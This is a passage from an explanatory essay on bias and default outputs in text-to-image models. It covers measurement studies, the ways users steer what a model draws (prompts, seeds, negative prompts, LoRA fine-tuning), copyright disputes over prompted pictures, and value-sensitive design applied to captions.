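The researchers used the same seed, the number that determines the starting noise, for all 130 prompts. With other seeds, the pictures shared some motifs but often looked different. The guidance formula may explain this, assuming that Midjourney works roughly like Stable Diffusion. If the model doesn't recognise the prompt, the estimates with and without it are nearly the same, and the term in square brackets almost vanishes. The picture then depends mainly on the starting noise and on what the model draws without a prompt,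 so two meaningless prompts with the same seed would give similar pictures.

The second part of the study avoided this problem by using pictures that other people had made, mostly with random seeds. Simonen and colleagues collected 189,432 short prompts and 757,728 pictures from Midjourney's public chat channels, dating from July 2022 to March 2025. They used CLIP to group similar pictures, then removed groups whose prompts shared a word or had related meanings. This left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 pictures, or about 4.8% of the total. None of the ten images from the first part appeared, but many groups had similar themes, such as portraits, floating towns and endless staircases.

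The researchers included only prompts of up to 25 characters, which are more likely to produce default images, and chose their cut-offs after inspecting more than 100 ways of grouping the pictures. The 4.8% is therefore not an estimate of how often default images occur on Midjourney. The researchers believe gaps in the training data are the main cause of default images, but had no access to the model or the data. Undisclosed prompt rewriting could also contribute.

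The researchers also showed 48 people four pictures with prompts and asked them to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7. A default image scored 2.4 on average, and a picture that matched its prompt scored 4.6. Another picture scored 4.9, although the researchers had secretly replaced "raven" in its prompt with a made-up word before generating it. The picture looked as if it could contain a raven. The study shows that people may be satisfied with a picture generated without part of their request, but it used only one picture of each kind, so it can't show how common this is.

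### Is there a neutral default?

DALL·E 3's tendency to draw young white women is a reason to correct a model's defaults, while Gemini's racially diverse Vikings are a reason to leave them alone. People who disagree about such cases often have different views of what a picture should show when the prompt doesn't specify it.

One answer is that the model's output should match the proportions in its training data. This would preserve differences between contexts, such as pictures of Vikings and pictures of dog walkers. But a developer can't achieve it by leaving the model alone, because at the usual guidance scale a 60 to 40 split in the data could become 95 to 5 in the output. The developer would have to correct for that deliberately, and would need a reason to treat the web's proportions as the right ones.

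Matching the real population, so that 45% of pictures of doctors show women if 45% of doctors are women, still requires choosing which population to match. The percentage varies between countries and decades, and a product such as Gemini has users in most of the world. OpenAI admitted that DALL·E 3's default might not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region". A product could use the statistics of the user's own country, but users also ask for pictures of other places. Population statistics also don't cover other details of a picture, such as the lighting in a consulting room.

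Researchers often measure bias against equal shares. Park and colleagues' score is zero when every category appears equally often. This standard needs no population statistics, but the target share depends on which categories are listed. Each ethnic group would appear in 25% of pictures if the list had four groups, and in about 17% if it had six. Equal shares would also produce the Black Nazi soldiers again unless something recognised what the prompt implied but didn't state. In FairPro, a language model makes that judgement, so the choices of the model's developer again affect the pictures.

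Kiden and colleagues doubt that percentages can settle the question. After working with 59 people from 19 countries, they concluded that members of a culture should evaluate how image models depict it. Members can notice that a birthday party looks wrong even if the guests' ages and skin colours match the statistics. The study also found disagreement within communities, so consulting them won't always produce one answer.

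In *Prompting Aesthetic Ideologies of Generative Text-to-Image AI*, Philipsen argues that no way of depicting the world is neutral. She asked Midjourney for a group of scholars at a conference in Iceland and got four pictures that looked like photographs, though she hadn't asked for photographs. Following the art historian Norman Bryson, she argues that viewers find a picture realistic because they have learned its conventions. In this view, a Renaissance fresco with accurate perspective is no closer to a neutral copy of the world than a medieval stained-glass window.

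Her argument is persuasive about style, where no fact makes a photograph more correct than a woodcut. It is weaker when a prompt refers to a real event. Google could be wrong, for example, about who served in the German army in 1943. Developers can therefore rule out some defaults as inaccurate even if they can't find a neutral one.

Simonen and colleagues suggest that image generators could ask users for clarification, as some language models do, or show which words they failed to interpret. Asking would let users choose the doctor's sex themselves. But a picture has too many unspecified attributes to ask about them all, so the developer would still decide which ones to ask about. Many users who just want a quick picture would also find the questions annoying. Asking makes most sense when the model doesn't recognise a word. A Finnish user who types *kinkku* (ham) would be better off with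 a question than with one of Midjourney's default images.

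## How far users can steer the result

A user doesn't have to wait for an image generator to ask who the doctor should be. Adding a word to the prompt may be enough, and researchers can measure how much that word achieves. Let c be an open prompt such as "a doctor", and c′ the same prompt with a request for attribute a, such as "a woman doctor". The effect of the request is

p(a|c′) − p(a|c)

If women appear in 10% of a model's pictures when the prompt leaves gender open and in 90% when a word requesting women is added, that word has raised their share by 80 percentage points. A difference near zero can mean that the model failed to follow the request or that it was already producing the requested attribute without it.

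### What users get without asking

Early audits of image models counted people by race and gender in pictures of different jobs. For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues generated 100 faces with Stable Diffusion for each of ten occupations and classified them with CLIP. CLIP classified 99% of the software developers as white, compared with 56% of real American software developers, and every flight attendant as a woman. The model also had defaults for objects. When the prompt was "a photo of a front door", 99% of the pictures were closer to the doors it generated for North America than to those it generated for Asia or Africa. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni and colleagues, 2023) covered about 150 occupations and several models, and again found mostly men and white people.

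Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested whether later versions of Stable Diffusion had improved. They gave four generations of the model the same 20 occupations in five wordings, with 20 pictures of each. Software labelled 77% of the people as men for versions 1.5 and 2.1, 81% for XL and 70% for 3 Medium. Women make up 48% of American scientists but at most 18% of those in any version's pictures. Every picture was 512 by 512 pixels, smaller than XL and 3 Medium are designed for, which may have affected the results for those two.

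*BiasIG* (2026) found that newer models, including XL, were fairly balanced by sex but much less so by race. The two studies used different prompts and scores, so neither measures how biased a model is in general. Midjourney's results seem closer to Gupta and Brown's. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt named only the occupation.

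Gupta and Brown also report that newer versions were more sensitive to wording, but this evidence is weak because the average variation they measured, between 10 and 13 percentage points, is close to what chance alone can produce. With 20 pictures per wording, chance can make the share of men vary by about 11 points (√(0.5 × 0.5/20)) for a job that is evenly split.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) offers much stronger evidence, with 400 pictures per wording. Balestri tested four near-synonyms, each followed by "photorealistic", on OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

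| Prompt | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |

Typing "someone" instead of "a human being" into GPT Image 1.5 raised the share of women by 72 percentage points. This is a large influence but hardly control, because nothing in the two phrases would lead a user to expect the difference. None of the four phrases changed the racial mix much. The software Balestri used classed 96% of all the generated people as white, and none of Gemini's 1,600 as Black or Asian. OpenAI and Google have since released newer image models.

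Users also rarely mention looks when they ask for a teacher or a doctor, yet they tend to get attractive people. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) gave 27 image generators prompts that combined occupations, sexes and 14 racial, ethnic and national categories. They asked 550 American adults to rate the attractiveness of a sample of the faces, mixed with photographs of real people, from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.1. All 23 generators with enough ratings scored higher, by 0.3 to 2.1 points, and the gap between Midjourney's faces and the photographs grew from version 6 to version 8.

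The same study suggests that specifying one attribute can change another. Adding "Nigerian" to a prompt, for example, may also change how attractive the person looks. Two programs trained to predict attractiveness ratings gave higher average scores to people prompted as White than to people prompted as Black or Nigerian, for every generator. The programs may be biased themselves, but the gap was much smaller when they scored photographs of real White and Black people. Their scores agreed only moderately with human ratings, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

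Instead of specifying a person, a user can ask for variety. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested diversity instructions on five models, using prompts for five occupations. Grok-2's software engineers and chief executives went from all men to all women, while the share of women among FLUX.1-dev's athletes fell from 40% to 22%. With only ten pictures per condition, the fall may be due to chance, but the switch from all men to all women is not. A general request for diversity doesn't specify the mix, so the result depends on the model and can be as uniform as before.

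### Asking for the opposite of a stereotype

Bianchi and colleagues also tried to override Stable Diffusion's defaults through the prompt. "A poor person" had produced faces with dark skin, so they asked for "a white poor person". Most of the faces still had darker skin, now combined with features such as blue eyes. When they asked for "an African man and his mansion", the model drew a simple or broken-down building. When they asked for "A wealthy African man and his house", the man wore a suit but the house was no better. Suitable pictures did exist on the web, where a Google image search found an African man in front of an ornate house.

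OpenAI's DALL·E failed in a similar way despite its safeguards. Given the prompt "a disabled woman leading a meeting", it showed visibly disabled people listening to someone else. The problem disappeared when the researchers replaced "disabled" with "blonde".

These tests show that such failures happened but not how often, because Bianchi and colleagues deliberately chose striking examples. Captions may explain some of the failures. Caption writers rarely mention that somebody is white, so a model is trained on very few examples of "white" describing a person.

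For each of 1,831 scenes, Dai and colleagues wrote one prompt that asked for a stereotype and another that asked for its opposite. Qwen-Image followed 72% of the requests for the stereotype and 48% of the requests for the opposite. In scenes where all three pictures from a prompt that left the choice open had shown the stereotype, the figures were 97% and 54%.

The 97% is weak evidence that the model followed the request, because a model that ignored the added word would also have scored close to 100% in those scenes. The 54% success rate for requests that went against the stereotype is a better measure of the user's influence, since none of the open-prompt pictures had shown the requested attribute. In another 31% of cases, the picture showed the stereotype that the user had tried to avoid. In scenes without a stereotyped default, only 3% of pictures showed the opposite of what the user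 had requested, but requests failed even more often, mostly because the pictures showed neither attribute clearly.

Trying again helps with some prompts. The 54% success rate is an average over many scenes. If it applied to every attempt, four attempts would produce at least one suitable picture 96% of the time (1 − 0.46⁴). But for "a woman mover helping with relocation", Qwen-Image drew a man every time, so more attempts would probably not have helped.

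It also helps to know which default to work against. Dai and colleagues had a language model rewrite the open prompts to make the pictures less stereotyped. They scored the results from 0 to 100, giving credit only to pictures that still fitted the original prompt. The score stayed about the same, going from 27.4 to 26.6, when the model rewrote the prompts without being told the stereotype. It rose to 36.0 when the researchers named the stereotype. A user who has seen only four pictures often won't know which stereotype to name.

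These rates, too, apply only to scenes chosen for their stereotyped defaults. The researchers tested explicit requests on only one other model, Stable Diffusion 3, where the gap was even larger in the scenes with the strongest defaults. *BiasIG* found fewer failures on explicit requests in more advanced models, so the newest commercial systems may do better.

### Adding cultural detail

Users can steer a model less easily by prompt when it has learned little about the thing they want. In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) collected the names of 300 foods, garments, buildings, artworks, celebrations and people from 64 countries. They generated pictures from each name alone, and then from the name plus its country, its category, or both.

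One example is banku, a Ghanaian dumpling. The name alone produced an image of a bank, and adding "Ghana" produced a man. The model drew food only when the prompt also included "dumpling", and a Ghanaian viewer said that it looked like a generic dumpling. With DALL·E 3, adding detail to the prompt improved images of a Greek amphora but not of a jebena, an Ethiopian coffee pot.

To find such cases without collecting real photographs, the researchers measured the cosine similarity, as in a CLIP score, between pictures generated from a name and pictures generated from its category. Pictures for "pierogi" scored 0.83 against the model's generic dumplings, and pictures for "banku" scored 0.49. A low score suggests that the model hasn't learned what kind of thing the name refers to. The score is a rough guide, because its rank correlation with people's judgements of how closely the pictures resembled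 the real thing was at most 0.38.

The researchers also hired three people from each country to rate pictures of items from their own culture by how likely they would be to find such an image in their country. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large averaged 3.0 out of 5, and the much older version 1.5 averaged 2.7. In general comparisons where people pick the better of two pictures, the newer model would win about 93% of the time, so most of the improvement that users noticed was in something other than cultural accuracy. But three raters can't represent a country, and the study treats each country as one culture.

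Users also need to know the subject to add more detail. A Ghanaian cook can tell the model that banku is a dumpling and see that the result is wrong. Someone who knows the word only from a novel can do neither, and may accept the generic dumpling the model produces.

### Ten artists and their workarounds

de Groote and Riccio, in *Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, watched ten artists try to get past a model's defaults. The six women and four men came from seven countries and worked in fields such as film, design and games. Each first described a picture that they expected an image model to get wrong. They then had up to ten attempts with Stable Diffusion 3 on a free website, thinking aloud as they worked.

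Some workarounds succeeded. A Singaporean artist wanted a realistic picture of a Japanese girl in a kimono but got anime. She suspected that the word "kimono" was the cause and asked for "Japanese traditional ethnic costume" instead. This produced a realistic picture, although she thought the girl looked Chinese or Vietnamese. An Italian film-maker avoided the usual Tuscan scenery by describing a southern Italian landscape in detail, including the wind farms and the humidity.

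Telling the model what to leave out worked less well. An artist from the games industry asked for a female AI researcher and got polished young white women. She tried "no glasses", "no white person" and "no pretty face", but the features stayed. Captions in training data mostly describe what a picture contains, so they provide few examples of such instructions. An Argentinian artist who asked for a gay man kept getting muscular, half-dressed figures, even after adding "fully clothed". He finally got a clothed man by setting the scene in the mountains in winter, but he had originally wanted a man in a city.

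Sometimes the correction introduced another stereotype, which de Groote and Riccio call a "secondary bias". When the artist from the games industry specified that her researcher was Japanese, the image changed from a bright office to one where it was dark outside, which she linked to the idea that Japanese people overwork. When an Italian designer asked for a tired café owner at the end of a long shift, the blonde women in the images still smiled and posed, while the Gambian and Latin American women looked serious and busy.

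The study can't show how common these problems are, because the artists chose subjects they expected to go wrong. The website also made an entirely new picture after every change to the prompt, so the dark office might have come from the word "Japanese" or from different starting noise, and one picture isn't enough to tell which. The study is better evidence of the work involved, since an artist with a clear picture in mind could use up all ten attempts on a detail such as a man's clothes.

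### Controls beyond the prompt

A user who runs a model locally can remove the uncertainty about the dark office by fixing the seed. The same seed, prompt and settings produce practically the same picture, so the user can change one word and see how the picture changes. Commercial systems often don't allow this. Dai and colleagues could set the starting noise in Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3, but with GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 they used seeds only to vary their requests.

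Local software also offers a better way to exclude things. In Stable Diffusion, a negative prompt n takes the place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula:

ε_w = ε(x,n) + w[ε(x,c) − ε(x,n)]

With a negative prompt n and a guidance scale w above 1, each step moves the picture away from n as well as towards the main prompt c. A user can enter "glasses" as the negative prompt instead of writing "no glasses" in the main prompt. This only changes the direction of each step, so it doesn't guarantee a face without glasses. Negative prompts also didn't work for some of the artists.

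A reference image lets the user specify things that are tedious to describe. The program can add noise to the user's picture, as in training, and start from that instead of from pure noise. A little noise leaves most of the picture intact, while more noise leaves only the broad layout and colours, and the program fills in the rest from the prompt. Other tools take a sketch or the outline of a pose. Layout and lighting seem to be largely settled early in generation, so a user who supplies them makes some of the choices that are hardest to control with words.

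Editing narrows the model's freedom further. The user marks an area, such as the doctor's coat, and the program regenerates that area while keeping the rest. By repeating this, a user can settle the picture part by part. But the model still fills each marked area according to its own tendencies. *Exploring Social Bias in Downstream Applications of Text-to-Image Foundation Models* (Saravanan, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2023) reports social biases in Stable Diffusion's edits too.

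The most powerful method is to train the model further. A user who wants a particular clinic's uniform can collect twenty photographs of it, caption them with an invented word, and train until the model connects the two. Most hobbyists use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights W alone and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

A user can fine-tune a model by training two small matrices whose product is added to a fixed weight matrix. If the weight matrix is 1,000 by 1,000, the small ones can be 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000. The user then trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million, which a home computer can manage. This training changes the probabilities of the model's outputs, even for prompts the user never thought about. If a user trains the model on twenty photographs of people in a uniform and all of them show women, the model may start to associate the uniform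 with women.

### When a user becomes a developer

A user who fine-tunes an image model selects pictures, writes captions and adjusts weights, which is the work of a curator and a developer. They steer only their own pictures until they publish the model. Other people can then prompt a model whose defaults the user helped to set.

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If they can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The new provider's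 duties cover only the modification.

A hobbyist will not reach the Commission's threshold of a third of 10²³ operations by accident, because a fast graphics card that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about three and a half years to carry out that many. The amount of computation is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of influence over the output. An evening's training on twenty photographs can change nearly every picture of a doctor that a model produces, and the person who publishes that version would still be far below the threshold.

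### Who is the author of a prompted picture?

Control also matters in copyright law, where it helps determine who gets credit. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but anyone may use the idea itself. A user who types "a doctor at work" has clearly supplied an idea, but people dispute whether a longer prompt, or hundreds of prompts, can amount to expression.

The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone don't give users enough control over current systems to make them authors. One example is a picture by Google's Gemini of a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt was long and detailed, but it didn't specify the cat's breed, size, pose or expression, or mention the human hand that holds the newspaper. The Office also noted that the same prompt can produce many different pictures. In its view, revising a prompt repeatedly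 amounts to rolling the dice again, and choosing the best result doesn't count as creating it.

The Office did accept that users can own the copyright in what they contribute themselves, such as a drawing that remains recognisable in the output, a creative arrangement of generated pictures, or sufficiently original changes to them. It also accepted that its conclusion on prompts might change if future systems give users more control.

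Jason Allen's dispute with the U.S. Copyright Office is the hardest case for this position. Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney, using at least 624 prompts and revisions by his account, and then retouched it. The work won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Office refused to register it because Allen would not exclude the parts Midjourney had generated from his claim. In September 2024 he sued in federal court in Colorado to overturn the refusal, in *Allen v. Perlmutter*. He argued that he had a specific picture in mind and directed the software until it produced that picture, much as a photographer uses a camera.

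In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court held that a man named Li was the author of a picture of a young woman he had made with Stable Diffusion. A blogger had published the picture with a poem without asking him, and the court awarded Li 500 yuan. Li had chosen and ordered the prompts, set technical parameters, and adjusted his instructions after seeing the first results until he was satisfied. The court found that these choices reflected his own aesthetic judgement. It treated the model as a tool, and reasoned that its designers could not be the authors because they had contributed nothing to this particular picture.

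Both authorities require a human contribution to the expression. Almost any generated picture has many details that the user decided and many that the prompt left open, and the two authorities focused on different ones. The Beijing court found that Li had decided enough to make the picture his, while the Copyright Office found that the prompt had left too much undecided.

The Beijing court was right that Li's choices made a difference to the picture. But users can change a picture without controlling how it changes, as the effect of typing "someone" instead of "a human being" shows. The Office's point about varying results is also weaker than it looks, because a user who fixes the seed can get the same picture every time, though that user still can't foresee what the picture will look like. Photographers can't foresee everything either, and they own their photographs, so the disagreement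 is about how much of a picture its author has to intend.

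## Value-sensitive design applied to data, captions and defaults

Image models affect people other than the developers and users involved in disputes about authorship. A hospital may publish a doctor's portrait that a curator later adds to a training set, and the doctor's patients may see generated images of doctors who look nothing like her. Value-sensitive design is a method for identifying such people and considering what matters to them while designers can still change the technology. Batya Friedman, an information scientist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues have developed it since the 1990s.

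### Where bias comes from

One root of the method is *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), in which Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. A model that gives most of its pictures golden light has a systematic tendency, but it treats nobody unfairly. Friedman and Nissenbaum sort bias by its origin:

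- **Preexisting bias** comes from society. For example, caption writers' habit of mentioning race mostly when someone isn't white can carry over to a model trained on their captions.
- **Technical bias** comes from the tools. A high guidance scale can exaggerate a slight lean towards male doctors, even if nobody involved has any opinion about doctors.
- **Emergent bias** appears in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers assumed. Midjourney answered the Tagalog word for "child" with one of its default images, so a product that suits English speakers puts Tagalog speakers at a disadvantage once they adopt it.

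A result can have more than one cause. OpenAI's model showed chief executives almost entirely as men, and both the original data and OpenAI's filters contributed to this. The cause of a result affects how it can be fixed. A curator can rewrite uneven captions and a developer can lower the guidance scale before release, but nobody can test a product on users it doesn't have yet.

### How the method works

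Value-sensitive design extends this concern with bias to other values. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2019) defines a value as something important to people in their lives, with an emphasis on ethics. It lists thirteen values that computer systems often affect, including privacy, autonomy, identity, accountability and freedom from bias.

Value-sensitive design combines three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, the design team works out whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In an empirical investigation, the team studies people, for example through interviews, surveys or experiments. In a technical investigation, the team studies which values the technology's features help or hinder, or designs better ones. A team can start with any of these and usually goes back and forth between them.

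Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, describe a project on cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. The researchers first worked out that informed consent requires people to receive the relevant information, understand it, be competent to decide, decide voluntarily and have a clear chance to refuse. They then found that two popular browsers still accepted every cookie by default in 1999, as they had in 1995, without telling new users. They built a sidebar for the Mozilla browser that listed each cookie as it arrived. After trials, they added minimal distraction as a requirement, because people who face too many requests start to accept or refuse by rote. An image generator that asked users about every unspecified attribute would have the same problem.

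People who interact with a system or its output are its direct stakeholders, and everyone else it affects is an indirect stakeholder. The designers of medical record systems, for example, have often thought about doctors and insurers but neglected patients, who may never touch the system. These are roles, so one person can have several. Friedman and Hendry call one indirect role the "human data point", meaning someone whose data a system records without giving them access to it. The doctor in the training set has that role. Because almost anyone could count as an indirect stakeholder of some systems, Friedman and colleagues advise designers to prioritize people whom the system affects strongly and large groups whom it affects somewhat.

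When values conflict, value-sensitive design treats the conflict as a constraint and looks for a design that respects both sides. The developers of UrbanSim, a program that simulates how a city might develop, faced residents who wanted walkable streets and others who wanted room for business. The developers committed themselves to fairness, accountability and democracy, and let residents choose which results to compare. This affected the engineering, because simulating walking requires a much finer map than simulating car traffic.

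Friedman and Hendry add that people sometimes agree on a feature for different reasons, as when one household wants to save money on electricity and another wants to save energy. When no good solution is in sight, Friedman and Hendry recommend waiting. Google did this in 2024 when it paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people, although only after release.

### Should captions name race or sex?

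A team writing new captions for photographs that will train a general image generator has to decide whether to name the apparent race or sex of the people shown.

The conceptual investigation starts by identifying the stakeholders. The generator's users and the people who write or check the captions are direct stakeholders. Indirect stakeholders include the people in the photographs, the photographers, web authors, and everyone the generated pictures represent. The doctor with the hospital portrait could have several of these roles at once if she also takes photographs and uses the generator to illustrate a talk.

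Users have an interest in autonomy, which here means being able to ask for a woman doctor and get one. The people in the photographs have an interest in privacy and identity, since a caption may record a stranger's wrong guess about who they are. Photographers and web authors may have chosen their descriptions carefully and not want a program to replace them. People depicted in the generated images want freedom from bias, which can be a reason for or against naming race in captions. Users will find it hard to correct a generator that shows nearly everyone as white if the captions don't mention race, but mentioning it also makes it easier to request demeaning pictures of a particular group.

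The harm to the people photographed depends partly on who can read the captions. If the dataset stays private, a wrong guess in a caption affects what the model learns but exposes the person to few readers. If the curator publishes it, anyone can search it for people of a particular apparent race. Publication also lets outsiders check the captions, so privacy conflicts with accountability. Friedman and Hendry describe a similar conflict over American campaign donation records, which were already public but became much easier to search when government offices put them online.

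For the empirical investigation, the team could ask volunteers for photographs and descriptions of themselves, then count how often the captioning model agrees with the descriptions from each group. It could also study how often prompts name race or sex, and why. Friedman and Hendry also advise comparing what people do with what they say, since users who tell an interviewer they want varied pictures may keep choosing the same kind. The team can question its users much more easily than the strangers in scraped photographs, so its evidence will probably favour the users.

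Some evidence already shows that caption writers mention gender and race unevenly and that annotators often disagree about race. It also suggests that a model may rarely draw something its captions never named, even when a user asks for it, so leaving "woman" out of captions would probably have drawbacks too.

The technical investigation compares the options.

| Captioning rule | Likely effect for users | Likely effect for the people photographed |
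|---|---|---|
| Let the captioning model decide | Requests work better for the groups it names often | The model singles out some groups |
| Never name the attribute | "Doctor" keeps the data's proportions, but "woman doctor" may fail | No guesses in the captions |
| Name it for everyone | Requests work better, but few captions resemble the plain prompt "doctor" | A guess about every person |
| Name it for an equal random share of each group | Both "doctor" and "woman doctor" have examples | Guesses about a small share of people |
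| Use only what the web page states | Requests work unevenly, because web authors name the attribute unevenly | No new guesses |
| Keep labels in a separate file | No help with requests, but curators can count who appears | Guesses that the image model never learns |

Naming sex in only a random share of captions eases the conflict between avoiding wrong captions and teaching the image model the words for sex. Suppose there are a million photographs, each of one person, and the captioning model gets the sex wrong 2.5% of the time. Naming sex in every caption would produce 25,000 wrong captions. Naming it in a random 10% would produce 2,500 and still leave 100,000 captions from which the image model can learn the words. Because the captions name sex at the same rate for men and women, the plain word "doctor" stays paired with men and women in the same proportions as in the photographs of doctors.

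Relying on web pages respects people's own descriptions better, but equalizing the rates then requires many deletions. In the earlier example of 100 doctors, a curator who wanted to lower the women's rate to the men's 10% would have to delete "woman" from 17 of the 20 captions that say "woman doctor", leaving three.

For sex, the random share seems the best compromise, as long as the captioning model can omit sex when a picture is unclear and the team checks that it doesn't omit it more often for one group. The case for naming race is weaker, because annotators agree less and no list of categories is settled. The team could keep rough labels in a separate file for counting and name race in captions only where the source states it, though that would preserve some of the existing unevenness.

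The team could then train small models on each kind of caption, count who appears in the pictures generated for the prompts "doctor" and "woman doctor", and show the pictures to members of the groups they depict.

### Asking the people depicted

Rida Qadri and colleagues tried the last of these steps with finished models in *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), asking people from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh to assess pictures of their own cultures. The participants found that models failed to recognise some cultural subjects, treated the culture of dominant groups as the default, and repeated familiar tropes about South Asia. Qadri and colleagues call this an outsider's gaze.

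Kiden and colleagues planned to turn a long list of cultural features into a standard test. They held three online workshops with 34 people, where participants with expertise in culture warned them against a universal checklist, and the researchers instead had members of each culture judge the pictures together. Participants also wanted developers to consult communities both before and after building a model, and worried about losing control of the cultural knowledge they shared. One suggested that a model should refuse to depict a small community that doesn't want developers to use its data.

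For the evaluation, the researchers generated 312 pictures with Gemini, running each of 13 prompts three times for each of eight countries. A member of the research team and two other people from each country wrote down what they expected to see, rated the pictures and discussed them. They found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures, about half of which they also found demeaning.

The Swiss group found a stereotype in every picture but considered none of the stereotypes demeaning, because the pictures matched an idealised image that Switzerland promotes to tourists. The Ugandan group called 60% of its pictures demeaning. Even pictures of Kampala, the capital, showed rural scenes and poor people, and the group feared they would put tourists off. Irish evaluators laughed at how often alcohol appeared in family pictures, but those living abroad connected it with slights they had experienced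 there.

Members of the same group also disagreed. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the Pakistani group averaged 0.53, the South Korean group 0.01 and the Nigerian group −0.06. Two Nigerian men saw nothing demeaning in a portrait that a Nigerian woman found demeaning, and she was the only one of the three still living in Nigeria. The Pakistani group consisted of women of similar ages, and a developer who consults a group like that may mistake agreement among similar people for a national consensus.

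The study used only English prompts and treated each country as a culture. The researchers also suspected that Gemini was reusing material from recent requests, which would make its pictures more alike than the model alone would. They could not check this or change the product from outside Google.

### How image models depict success and pleasure

Defaults also affect what an abstract value looks like. In *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026) took 70 values, mostly from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, and wrote a positive and a negative prompt for each, such as "a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person". They generated 50 pictures per prompt with each of four models, or 28,000 in total. An AI model described the pictures, and software grouped the descriptions into 56 kinds of situation.

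To measure variety, the researchers calculated the effective number of situations for each value and model:

N = 1 / Σ_c π_c²

Here π_c is the share of pictures that show situation c. If two situations appear equally often, N is 2. If one appears 90% of the time and the other 10%, N is about 1.2. The average N for positive values was 3.5.

In 63% of the pictures of success, a man in a suit sat at an office desk. Pictures of pleasure more often showed a woman, typically in swimwear on a beach or in a silk robe with a glass of wine. Across the positive values, 89% of the pictures showed one person alone, although most pictures of care showed people together. Clothes or tools associated with practical or service jobs, such as aprons and lab coats, dominated only 1.7% of the pictures.

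The phrase "a successful person" may itself encourage pictures of one person. When the researchers asked for "an image representing success" instead, and reworded the prompts for the other positive values in the same way, the share of images showing one person fell from 90% to 78%, so the wording explains only part of the pattern.

The researchers also compared the pictures with an earlier survey in which people from several countries listed situations where each value mattered to them. The survey answers had an effective number of 15.2, compared with about 3.5 for the models' pictures. For success, people mentioned sports training and exams as well as careers. The comparison is rough, because naming a situation where success matters differs from deciding how to draw a successful person.

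When prompted, the image models could draw more varied scenes than they produced by default. For the 20 values with the least variety, a language model wrote scenes that the image models had rarely or never produced, such as people of different ages celebrating at home. Adding these scenes to the prompts raised the effective number of visually distinct scenes from 3.5 to 25 for Qwen-Image. Much of this increase comes from the method, since 40 of every 50 pictures were based on 20 deliberately different descriptions.

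In value-sensitive design terms, this was mainly a technical investigation. The researchers chose which kinds of variety to look for and a language model invented the new scenes, so nobody asked the people depicted what should count as success. A developer could take the scenes from surveys instead, then ask groups like Kiden and colleagues' to judge the pictures.

### Can the method settle a conflict?

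The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objects that value-sensitive design has no ethical theory for deciding between values. Designers who rely on surveys may also treat what people value as what they ought to value. A default that showed only men as doctors would not be fair just because most users wanted it. In the captioning example, the investigations produced better options but could not show how to weigh a wrong guess about a stranger against a user's ability to ask for a woman doctor.

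Friedman and Hendry reply that moral philosophers haven't settled these questions either, so each project should choose and defend its own ethical framework. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes one attempt, in which Aimee van Wynsberghe used care ethics to guide the design of healthcare robots. Her framework emphasises attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness.

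Choosing an ethical theory would make the captioning team's reasons clearer, but it would not end the disagreement. A team that followed care ethics might put the people in the photographs first, while one that added up benefits might side with the users, who are far more numerous. Friedman and colleagues also don't rely on surveys alone, since UrbanSim's makers committed to fairness regardless of what residents preferred. Manders-Huits is right that the method doesn't supply such commitments, and a team should state its own before it sees the survey results.

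Another criticism is that designers still choose the values and the stakeholders. Alan Borning, who helped develop the method, and Michael Muller made a version of this criticism in *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012). They argued that the method's supporters had claimed too much about universal values and had presented lists of values without enough context. They also wanted publications to include more of what participants said and to make clear who the researchers were. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* describes the danger as "claiming unfounded moral authority".

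Friedman and Hendry accept part of this. They acknowledge that their list of values is incomplete and reflects particular traditions in moral philosophy, and they urge designers to state their own values openly. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* notes that the method's founders once held that some values are universal but now give no definitive answer on whether any are. Kiden and colleagues followed similar advice by describing their backgrounds and their doubts about the costs of AI.

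Openness does not give stakeholders any power over the final decision, however, because Friedman and Hendry leave value conflicts for the designer to settle. They also admit that they have no principled way to weigh an indirect stakeholder's interests against a direct one's. A company could therefore consult widely, publish every objection and still release the product unchanged.

### Consultation when anyone can use a model for anything

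An image generator can depict almost anyone, for almost any purpose, and its developer may change the model several times a year. The designers of a medical record system, by contrast, know roughly who will use it and why.

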